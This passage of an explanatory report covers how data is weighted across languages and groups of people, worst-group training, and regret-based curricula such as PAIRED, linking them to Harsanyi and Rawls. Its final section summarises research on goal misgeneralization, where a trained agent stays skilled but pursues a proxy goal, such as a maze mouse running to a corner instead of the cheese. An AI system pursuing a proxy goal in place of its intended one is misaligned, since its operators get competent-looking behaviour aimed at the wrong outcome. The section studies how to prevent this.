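units of fresh text. The first pass counts in full, and the constant $r$ sets how quickly later passes lose their value. If $r$ were 0.1, the 147 units would be worth about 85 fresh ones. Going to equal shares would raise the small language's training to 333 units, but these would be worth only about 106. The small language would gain about a quarter in effective text, and the large one would give up another 235 units of text that the model had never seen.

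A method called UniMax caps the number of passes over each language's data and divides the remaining training equally among the languages that don't reach the cap. With a cap of six, the small language gets 60 units, or 6% of the training, and the other two get 47% each.

The amount of text also depends on the unit used to measure it. Developers count text in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model processes one at a time. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4's tokenizer needed 11.7 times as many tokens for Burmese as for English. With that tokenizer, equal shares of tokens would give Burmese about a twelfth as much content as English.

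Lee and colleagues also trained small models for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia with different tokenizers. One tokenizer chooses its fragments to help whichever language it currently compresses worst. It scored 0.028 on a scale where 0 is perfect equality between languages, compared with 0.220 for the standard method. But the model that used it did no better on three multilingual tests of reasoning and comprehension, and did about two points worse on one. Equalising processing costs across languages is still worthwhile, since users often pay by the token, but it evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

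### Two developers who chose differently

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Gamayun Team, 2025) describes a small language model for 12 languages with a special focus on Russian. The team chose the languages based on business priorities and the data it had. To choose a sampling rule, it trained test models on Wikipedia and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better.

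| Sampling rule | English | Russian | Arabic | Bulgarian | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Exponent 0.3 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.88 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, six passes | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.15 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.3 improved performance in the low-resource language (one with little available data) by 17% and worsened it in English by 14%. The team kept the exponent at 1, saying it was "more concerned with the high-resource languages".

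This is an unusually frank statement of a value judgement. In the table, an exponent of 0.7 cost English a little over 1% and Russian about 3%, while the low-resource language gained 8%. Someone who cared about all the languages equally would probably have accepted that trade, but it is easy to understand why a company whose customers mostly write Russian refused it. UniMax is harder to defend here on any of the four aims, since it made English and Russian worse and did almost nothing for the languages it was supposed to help.

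Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) had nearly the opposite purpose in *Omnilingual ASR*. Their system turns speech into text in more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had supported before. They used two exponents, one to divide training between collections of recordings and one to divide each collection between languages. The error rate is roughly the percentage of characters the system gets wrong. Low-resource languages had under 10 hours of transcribed speech, medium-resource ones 10 to 50, and high-resource ones more than 50.

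| Exponents (collections, languages) | High-resource | Medium | Low-resource | Average over six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6.75% | 8.09% | 26.40% | 16.63% |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 6.54% | 7.86% | 23.09% | 14.45% |
| 0 and 0 | 6.28% | 6.12% | 21.14% | 14.55% |

Uniform sampling, with both exponents at 0, was best for low-resource languages by a wide margin. Surprisingly, it was also best on average for the other two classes. But the highest-resource class starts at 50 hours, so it includes many languages with far less data than English, and its average doesn't show that the largest languages got worse. On MLS, a collection of languages that already had plentiful data, the error rate rose from 3.20% to 3.86%.

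Keren and colleagues then chose exponents of 0.5 and 0.25 for their final models, even though uniform sampling had a lower error rate in all three classes. They were concerned about the range of audio, because uniform sampling did best on a collection with over 1,000 languages but little variety in its recordings, and worse on collections with more noise and more varied speakers. In a separate experiment that supports this concern, a model trained only on the narrow collection had an error rate of 36% on another collection, in languages it had already learned. A model trained on a wide mix of collections, but not on the one used for the test, had an error rate of 21%.

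The trade-off was now between speakers of small languages in quiet rooms and speakers of any language in noisy places, rather than between small languages and large ones. How the results were averaged helped settle the choice. The chosen exponents beat uniform sampling by a tenth of a percentage point when each of the six collections counts equally, which gives the thousand languages in the narrow collection a sixth of the weight. When languages count equally within each class, uniform sampling is almost two points better for the low-resource ones. Wanting a system that works outside a studio is a good reason for the choice, but it is a judgement about which failures matter more.

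The weighting of languages in a shared model matters less where somebody can pay to train the model further on a single language. Keren and colleagues did this with finished models, using 5 to 10 hours of speech for each language. For Luxembourgish, it cut the smallest model's error rate from about 20% to 10%. That training took about an hour on 32 processors, which is cheap for a company but more than most village schools can afford.

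### Whether large languages really lose

Researchers use the term "curse of multilinguality" for the drop in a model's performance on existing languages when more languages are added. The Gamayun Team trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same amount of English plus three other languages, and the second model was worse at English.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with larger models and many more languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens, always with 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages' shares followed the available text, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With an exponent of about 0.3 among the other languages, it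 rose from 2.675 to 2.707, still a small change.

Performance in English barely declined, but the design protected it by keeping 40 billion English tokens in every run. Text in the added languages therefore replaced text in the existing non-English ones. Performance in these existing languages also held steady when shares followed the amount of available text, partly because most of the added languages then got very little. The lower exponent gave the added languages a substantial share, and loss on the existing languages rose by up to about 0.1.

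On benchmarks, though, English scored around 50% when each language's share of the training data was proportional to its available text, and around 43% with the lower exponent, regardless of the number of languages. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to English benefiting from related languages such as German and French, which get less text when the exponent is lower. That may be only part of the explanation, because with 25 languages the two rules produced almost the same loss, but benchmark scores still differed by seven points.

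In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues varied the share of English in a mixture of 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held up until English reached about 40%, then got worse. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the total without harming performance in the others. The amount of text in a language seems to matter more than its percentage. A developer can therefore avoid a conflict between languages by training on more text, but if the total is fixed, adding text in one language means removing it from another.

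Foroutan and colleagues blame some of the damage from low exponents on the poor quality of text in very small languages, which the model sees repeatedly. The Gamayun Team reports something similar for Chinese, a large language. Past a certain point, adding Chinese text from a common web collection barely improved the model's Chinese, and its English got worse. Cleaning the text might help such languages more than any change to their weights.

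More recently, Dag and colleagues trained small mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The extra storage greatly reduced the harm that adding languages did to the existing ones. When they expanded the training from 12 languages to 200 and kept the amount of text per language the same, the average loss on the original 12 rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by only 0.014 in a model with 32 experts.

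They also looked at individual languages when a model expanded from 50 languages to 200. Getting the average loss of the original 50 back to its old level took 1.92 times the computing power. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before, but gains in the other 18 offset their losses in the average. Ensuring that none of the 50 was worse off took 2.32 times the original computing power, about a fifth more than restoring the average.

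Performance in large languages doesn't have to fall, then, but protecting it in each language costs money. This protection is also a separate aim from the four above. It preserves whatever each group already has, so it favours the groups that earlier developers chose to serve.

### Groups of people

Languages are convenient to weight because a program can usually tell which one a text is in, and developers can count the text. Similar mathematics applies to groups of people. In Rolf and colleagues' model, as before, $\sigma_g$ sets how much a group depends on its own examples and $p$ how fast its error falls as it gets more of them. If $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, the training share that gives the lowest average error is

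$$a_g = \frac{(w_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_k (w_k\,\sigma_k^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

At this point, moving one example from any group to another no longer lowers the average. If $\sigma_g$ is the same for every group, it cancels, leaving the sampling formula for languages, with population shares in place of amounts of text and an exponent of $1/(p+1)$.

The constants can matter as much as the population shares. Suppose the population splits 90 to 10 and $p = 1$. With equal constants, the best share for the small group is 25%, as in the earlier example. That share rises to 40% if $\sigma_g^2$ is four times as large for the small group, and falls to 14% if it is a quarter as large. The aim is the same in all three cases, so the shares differ only because of the facts about learning.

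The formula also gives a rough check on the exponents developers use to sample languages. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to real datasets, $p$ ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, which gives sampling exponents between 0.65 and 0.98. The comparison is loose, because none of those datasets was about languages and available text is not the same as population. But it suggests that a developer who uses 0.3 probably isn't just minimising average error. Either small languages are harder to learn from few examples, or the developer wants to favour them.

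Rolf and colleagues also tried choosing a mix specifically to reduce error for the worst-served group. They took 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, history and fantasy, and fitted their model to how well a program predicted the star ratings. They then used the model to choose the mix for a larger dataset. This mix had lower error for the worse-served genre than either equal shares or population shares, and its average error was no higher. But when they repeated the experiment ten times with different starting reviews, the recommended share of one genre for the largest dataset ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A small pilot can therefore show that the obvious mixes aren't the best ones without identifying the best mix.

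### When balancing groups changes their accuracy

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that more examples from a group often don't help that group, although everything above assumes they do.

In one medical experiment, they trained a model to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They then fine-tuned it on eleven datasets of the same size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and repeated this for many ways of dividing the patients. The model was equally accurate on older patients whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. In a similar experiment with photographs of skin lesions, the division that mattered was the source of the images. The model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if fine-tuning had left that source out.

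The usual explanations, a small share of the data and poor initial results, didn't predict which groups would improve with extra examples. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray training data, yet extra examples didn't reduce the model's loss on them. Some of the groups with the worst initial results hardly improved either. Larger shares won't produce equal accuracy for these groups, so a developer who wants to give them priority has to try something else, such as better images or a different model.

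Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer lies in how the model represents the groups internally. Before giving an answer, a model turns each image into a list of numbers. If two groups' lists look alike among patients with the same diagnosis, then whatever the model learns from one group will carry over to the other. They prove a version of this for the case where fine-tuning changes only the last step of the model. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far apart the groups' lists are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two models fine-tuned on different mixes,

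$$\left|\text{change in a group's accuracy}\right| \le 2\varepsilon + \left|\text{change in overall accuracy}\right|$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points. The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small, because at 0.17 it would allow a change of at least 34 points.

In a toy experiment, Alloula and colleagues trained a model to classify red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. Fine-tuning it on only red digits didn't reduce its accuracy on green ones, because colour has nothing to do with the answer. But when fine-tuning left out digits under 5, its accuracy on them fell sharply, because a model can't learn that 4 is even from examples of 6 and 8.

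They then tried the method on two large X-ray models built by other teams. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. A hospital with a limited budget might reasonably start by collecting X-rays taken from more angles.

I would be careful about taking this result as permission to ignore demographic groups, and Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse it to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. In the main experiments, the first round of training used a random sample that included every group, so "0%" meant only that a group was left out of fine-tuning. When they trained models from scratch, the effect on loss was up to ten times as strong, although the same kinds of groups were sensitive to the mix. The result also doesn't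 show whether two groups have equal error rates, because a model's performance can be unaffected by the mix and still be worse for one group at every setting.

### Who defines the groups

Someone has to choose the groups that every formula in this section takes as given. In one comparison, Alloula and colleagues divided patients into white and non-white, and they point out that a null result for this division doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant. Ethnicity might still matter a great deal for one of the many groups inside "non-white".

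The familiar ways of grouping people in a dataset may not be the most useful. Wang and colleagues describe how Gender Shades, a well-known study of face-analysis programs, grouped people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories change with time and place and include people who look very different. They suggest that dialect may have the most effect on how well programs detect abusive comments, although a lawyer checking for discrimination would still need to look at legally protected groups. Even if age is a standard category, it would be almost useless for dividing students who are nearly the same age.

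Developers may also be unable to find out who belongs to which group. Wang and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religious belief, and that American creditors must avoid discrimination without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex. People can decline to answer. A developer can guess membership from other information, such as an address, but wrong guesses can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Developers can instead look for cases the model handles badly, without using demographic labels, but these may just be hard or mislabelled cases from people who have nothing else in common.

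People who belong to several groups can be missing from a dataset that looks balanced. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 X-rays, 500 from women and 500 from men, with 500 from patients over 65 and 500 from patients under 65. If all the women are under 65 and all the men are over 65, the dataset contains no older women. Checking every combination of characteristics would reveal this gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 groups, so 10,000 patients would give an average of about ten per group.

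Small groups are hard to serve, and a model's error rate for them is also hard to measure. If the true error rate for a group is 10%, a test on 60 of its members could easily show anything from 3% to 18%. A tester who sees 3% may conclude that the model works well for the group, and one who sees 18% may divert effort from a group that needs it more. The smallest group in Alloula and colleagues' skin-lesion data had 60 images, and they say their measurements for it are less reliable.

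The common solution is to merge small groups, which makes the numbers more stable but hides how well the model works for each group. Keren and colleagues sorted their languages into 14 groupings, by family where a family was large enough and otherwise by similarity. When they compared sampling exponents, a further miscellaneous group had the highest error rate under every setting. With the exponents they chose, its error rate was about 25%, against an average of 12%. Their main results by grouping leave out the languages that fit none of the 14. In those results, the final model got no more than one character in ten wrong in 78% of 1,570 languages, but speakers of the omitted languages can't tell from that figure how well it would work for them.

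A developer has to divide people into groups somehow, but it can publish results for the smallest groups the data will support, with margins of error, and say which people fell outside every group. It can also ask people how they would divide themselves, since speakers of two dialects may know long before average scores show it that a single test won't work for both.

### Being covered and being watched

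More data about a group isn't always good for the group. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden people with surveillance or bypass their consent. Raising a group's share of the data means recording, photographing or questioning its members, and the groups missing from datasets often have little power to refuse. For some systems, greater accuracy can itself be harmful. If the police use face recognition to track members of a minority, a model that recognises them better makes the tracking easier.

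Keren and colleagues discuss a similar worry about languages, that outsiders may take recordings from a community and give nothing useful back. The community may also regard its language as its own to share or withhold. Some researchers have avoided small languages for these reasons. Keren and colleagues reply that leaving these languages out "is itself a decision" and also does harm. Without speech recognition, recorded folktales and speeches cannot be searched, speakers have no dictation or subtitles, and young people may drift towards a language that has these tools.

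In response, they worked with local organisations, paid native speakers for recordings and released the models for anyone to use. They also built a version that speakers can extend to a new language by supplying a few recordings with transcripts. On 32 languages kept out of training, this version had an error rate of 14.4% when given ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model given none. This gives a community some control over whether and when its language is added, although an error rate of 14.4% is still much higher than English speakers are used to.

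The reply is persuasive for dictation and subtitles, where the people who supply the data also benefit, but it has limits even there. The corpus that Keren and colleagues commissioned covers over 300 languages, so most of the system's 1,600 languages came from existing recordings. Paying speakers secures their own agreement, but not their community's. Anyone can use an open model, so a government can search its phone taps with the same model that a grandmother uses to search her village's stories.

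The reply fails for a system built to track people, because the people it covers never wanted the service. Leaving them out of the training data wouldn't reliably protect them either, since a system that recognises them badly may lead the police to the wrong person. No choice of weights solves both problems, and the group's underlying objection is to the use of the system.

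## Average, worst-case and regret rules in training curricula

In most of the examples so far, developers fixed the weights before training began. In a simulation, they can instead let an algorithm choose the scenarios. Dennis and colleagues matched three methods of choosing scenarios to three rules from the theory of decisions under ignorance, which covers choices made knowing what might happen but not how likely it is. Which system is best can depend on the rule used. Two of the rules correspond to well-known principles in moral philosophy for dividing benefits between people.

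### Three rules and three policies

A policy determines what a system does in every situation. Suppose a developer of delivery robots has to choose between three policies and has scored each out of 100 on dry pavement (an ordinary scenario) and on ice (a hard one).

| Policy | Dry pavement | Ice | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 22 | 48.5 | 22 | 25 |
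| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best achievable score there. If these three policies are the only options, the best achievable scores are 100 on dry pavement and 30 on ice, so B's regret is 25 on dry pavement and 8 on ice.

A developer who follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats scenarios as equally likely unless there is reason to think otherwise, and so picks A, which has the best average. A developer who follows Wald's maximin rule picks C, which has the highest worst score. One who follows Savage's minimax regret rule picks B, which has the smallest maximum regret.

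Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle. A program draws the settings of the simulation uniformly at random, and the robot learns to do well on average. Maximin corresponds to adversarial training, in which a second program learns to produce the situations where the robot scores lowest. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, produces situations where the robot's regret is highest.

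Each rule has an awkward feature. The average depends on how the developer divides up the possibilities. If she splits ice into black ice and packed snow, with the same scores on both, the averages become 33 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C, so B wins. The split doesn't affect the other two rules, because it changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret. Minimax regret depends on which policies are available. Without C, the best achievable score on ice drops to 22. A's largest regret is then 22 and B's is still 25, so the rule picks A instead of B. It seems odd that removing a policy the rule hadn't picked should reverse the choice between the other two. Maximin uses only each policy's worst score, so it would still pick C however high B scored on dry pavement.

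Fixed weights could also have produced all three choices. A has the highest expected score when the weight on ice is below about 53%, B when it is between 53% and 85%, and C when it is above 85%. But fixed weights can't always reproduce a rule's choice. One of Dennis and colleagues' examples has five scenarios, and a score from 75 to 100 counts as success. One policy scores 75 in every scenario. Each of five other policies scores 100 in four scenarios and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different scenario. Whatever the weights, at least one of these five has an expected score of 80 or more, so a developer who maximises the average always chooses a policy that fails somewhere. Minimax regret picks the policy that never fails, because its largest regret is 25 and the others' is 100.

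They also prove that almost any sensible rule amounts to maximising an average if the weights can differ from policy to policy. The main condition is that if one policy's worst result is better than another's best, the rule must not prefer the second policy. So an algorithm that follows maximin or minimax regret still chooses a scenario distribution, but one that changes in response to what the system can already do.

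### Scenarios that nobody can solve

Suppose the developer adds a third scenario, in which a wall blocks the pavement and every policy scores 0. The average still favours A. Minimax regret still favours B, because 0 is the best possible score at the wall, so no policy has any regret there. But maximin now ranks all the policies equally, since they all have a worst score of 0.

In training, the worst-case rule causes a worse problem than tied scores. A program rewarded for lowering the robot's score will learn to build walls, and a robot that meets only walls learns nothing about ice. Dennis and colleagues saw this problem with a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop while an adversary pushed on its joints. They limited the adversary's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept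 it there.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in mazes where a simulated mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. When an algorithm selected mazes for low scores, in most runs about 80% of the mazes it kept were impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary randomly generated mazes. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

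A developer can make maximin usable by removing the impossible cases. This is easy for a maze, since a short program can check whether a path exists. It is much harder for a conversation with a patient who describes symptoms vaguely, because nobody can say in advance whether a better chatbot would work out what was wrong. The developer can instead limit how difficult the adversary may make the scenarios, but a person has to set that limit, and it largely determines the scenario distribution.

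### How PAIRED works

Minimax regret needs the best achievable score in each scenario, which is usually unknown. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it by training a second policy alongside the first. The protagonist is the policy that the developer wants to use, the antagonist is the one it is compared with, and a third program, the adversary, builds the scenarios. In the maze experiments, each round went as follows:

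1. The adversary places the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret from the difference between their scores.
4. It adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to make this difference larger, and the protagonist to make it smaller.

If $\theta$ stands for the maze, $\pi^P$ for the protagonist, $\pi^A$ for the antagonist and $U_\theta$ for the score in that maze, the estimate is

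$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$$

In practice, Dennis and colleagues estimated regret using the antagonist's best score and the protagonist's average score, which made the estimate less noisy. Both agents score 0 in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building one.

The method also produces a curriculum that gets gradually harder, because a policy scores more for reaching the goal quickly. The score for success is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed steps used. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist scores 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 in one that takes it 200. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, regret is about three times as high in the easier one. The adversary therefore does best by building the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist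 improves.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium, where the protagonist can't improve against the other two and they can't jointly improve against it. Training isn't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. In tests on human-designed mazes, PAIRED's policies solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Policies trained against a worst-case adversary managed 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. PAIRED clearly did best, but a policy that fails in 82% of trials on a solvable maze is far from minimax regret.

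One weakness is that the antagonist may not find the best solution either. If neither policy can solve a difficult maze, the estimated regret is zero, as if the maze were impossible, and the adversary isn't rewarded for building more like it. The way the adversary builds mazes also matters. In another version, it filled in the grid one square at a time, and the longest routes that policies learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained square-by-square adversary built mostly impossible mazes, so the policies never got started.

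### Training for the worst-off group

Developers also apply the worst-case rule to groups of people. In group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, they train a system to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \lambda_g L_g(f)$$

The worst-case rule uses the weighted sum from the start of the report, except that an imaginary opponent picks the weights $\lambda_g$ after seeing the system $f$. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Of the four chatbots in the previous section, the rule selects model D.

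*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes a simple way to do this during training. Every group starts with the same weight. At regular intervals, the algorithm measures each group's loss $L_g$, multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. If two groups have losses of 0.04 and 0.30 and $\eta$ is 5, one update changes their weights from 50% each to about 21% and 79%. The algorithm then trains mostly on the second group until that group's loss falls or the first group's loss rises to match it.

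Their own method draws examples in these proportions, so a group with a weight of 79% supplies 79 of every 100 examples. They needed this because the standard technique for protecting the privacy of people in the data caps how much any one person's example can change the model. That cap can cancel the extra weight that group DRO gives to a small group. Adjusting both the sampling and the cap gave higher accuracy for the worst-off group than earlier private methods, without lowering average accuracy.

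The algorithm also has to know who belongs to which group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) deals with datasets in which some people haven't stated their group. Guessing each person's group could violate their privacy, so the method considers every way of assigning the unlabelled people to groups that roughly fits the known group sizes, and trains for the worst one. If the true assignment is among those considered, the true worst-group loss can't be higher than the loss the method minimises. The method may be too cautious when most labels are missing, because the worst assignment may look nothing like the real groups.

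Group DRO has a problem similar to that of the impossible maze. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are so blurred that no model could read them. That hospital's loss stays high whatever the developer does, so group DRO keeps giving it weight that could have helped another hospital.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an influential early method for choosing a language model's data mixture, reduces this problem by measuring losses against a reference. It trains a small reference model on a default mixture, then trains another small model with group DRO, treating domains such as web pages and code as the groups. During the second run, it raises the weight of domains where the new model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. It then averages the domain weights over that run to set the mixture for a large model. Lists of random serial numbers get little weight because both small models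 find them hard to predict. DoReMi is therefore closer to minimax regret than to maximin, although its reference is what an ordinary model achieved rather than the best that any model could.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mixture for one with 8 billion, and the larger model's average accuracy on a set of tests rose by 6.5 percentage points. They judged a worst-case method by average accuracy, which was reasonable for their purpose. Web pages are not owed fairness, and a developer may use the rule only because it helps the model learn. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) instead applies the worst-case rule to the tasks that the developer wants the model to do well. It gives more weight to the tasks that have improved least and adjusts the data mixture to help with them. If the tasks are in different languages, speakers of those languages have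 a stake in the rule.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

A robot's owner may accept bad days on ice in return for good days on dry pavement. But suppose the two columns of scores belong to two people, one living where it never freezes and the other where it usually does. Then policy A gives the first person 100 and the second nothing, and the first person's deliveries don't make up for the ones the second person doesn't get.

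The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both approached such conflicts by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which is Laplace's principle applied to people, and therefore choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, or wellbeing. Rawls thought that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would be choosing the basic terms of their whole lives. They would therefore follow maximin and arrange inequalities "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

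Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin gives absurd advice in ordinary life. Someone in a dull job in New York would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Rawls had already said that he meant the principle for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. He also put equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity ahead of maximin, as Rigobon (2023) points out in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*. Machine learning papers often call any worst-group method "Rawlsian", but Rawls's reasons don't obviously extend to a hospital's chatbot. They might extend to a system that decides who gets welfare payments across a whole country.

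Rigobon adds that group DRO is Rawlsian only between groups. Within each group it averages the losses, so it is utilitarian there. A group with a low average loss may include people for whom the system never works.

The levelling-down objection, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that strict equality can favour a change that harms some people and helps nobody. If two groups score 40 and 30, for example, cutting the higher score to 30 makes them equal. Critics sometimes raise this objection against worst-case rules too, but maximin is indifferent to the cut, because the worst score is 30 either way. That indifference is a fault, which a tie-break fixes by comparing the next worst-off when the worst-off do equally well under two options. I think it is a more serious problem that maximin allows any loss to the better-off for the slightest gain to the worst-off. In the robot example,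 moving from B to C takes 45 points from one person and gives the other 8.

There are also rules between the average and the worst case. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, discusses the power means:

$$M_p(s; w) = \left(\sum_{i} w_i \, s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of person or group $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores matter more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. (At $p = 0$, the geometric mean replaces the formula.) With equal weights in the robot example, A scores highest when $p$ is between about 0.95 and 1, B when it is between about −1.95 and 0.95, and C below that. Many people who reject both extremes would probably be happy with B, but the formula doesn't determine which $p$ they should use.

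Cousins also gets intermediate rules from a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then decides who in it the designer will be. An opponent with a free choice always picks the worst-off person, so the designer should follow maximin. If the opponent must instead use a lottery that gives no one more than a 70% chance, the designer expects 30 points from A, about 38 from B and 30 from C. With a cap of 50%, the designer should go back to comparing averages. Rigobon also moves between the average and the worst individual loss, using a single parameter for how risk-averse someone behind the veil would be. In experiments on real data, more complex models sometimes improved both measures, so a developer may be able to avoid part of the conflict with a better model.

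Minimax regret has no equally famous defender as a principle of justice. It is closest to the view that we should minimise the strongest complaint anybody could make, measured by how much better off that person could have been. This gives little weight to people whom no current system serves well. If the best achievable score for speakers of a small language is 30, a system that gives them 22 leaves them with a complaint of only 8. But the best achievable score may be low because earlier developers never collected data in their language. A method that measures regret against existing models would then treat the result of that neglect as the best that any system could do.

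### Learning the wrong goal

The case for minimax regret is strongest when a system can do well in every scenario but ordinary training rarely includes the important ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied one version of this problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

In the main example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner of the maze. A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner behave identically in almost every training maze. If the cheese is somewhere else after deployment, the second mouse runs skilfully to an empty corner. The researchers call going to the corner a proxy goal, and they use the term "distinguishing levels" for mazes where pursuing it leads to worse results than pursuing the true goal.

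The theorems use five quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- $\beta$ is their share in deployment, and is larger than $\alpha$.
- $C$ is an amount by which some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal falls short in each distinguishing level.
- $\varepsilon$ is how far from optimal the trained policy may be, since real training never quite reaches the optimum.
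- $V(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ for the true goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first theorem is about maximising the average score in training. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training average that perfectly pursues the proxy goal in deployment, with

$$V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \beta C$$

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes, $C$ is 0.8, and training gets within 0.01 of the optimum. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 in training, well within the 0.01 tolerance, but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy.

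The other theorem covers every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret. For all of these policies,

$$V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, with zero regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze. Its average regret is then also at most $\varepsilon$, however the mazes are mixed in deployment. With the numbers above, the mouse would lose at most 0.01.

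Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well this guarantee holds in practice. They varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three kinds of maze. The first was the corner maze. The second usually had the cheese on a dish, so going to the dish was the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes and plentiful in deployment, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time picking up more than it needed.

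Training on random mazes produced the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods keep a store of high-regret mazes and train the mouse on those. In the corner mazes, all of these methods produced the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did with fewer. The most advanced combination also made small edits to the stored mazes and calculated the best achievable score exactly. It performed well in all three settings at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. In the dish mazes, 1.5 billion steps of training on random mazes did less to prevent the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

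Calculating the best score exactly is possible only because the mazes are simple. The more realistic methods estimated it from the highest score the mouse had achieved in each maze. In the key mazes, this failed badly enough that the editing method did worse than random training. The mouse rarely stumbled on a high score in mazes with few chests, so the algorithm underestimated the best score and therefore the regret. The thresholds also depend on details of the set-up. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish less prominent in what the mouse could see, even random training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

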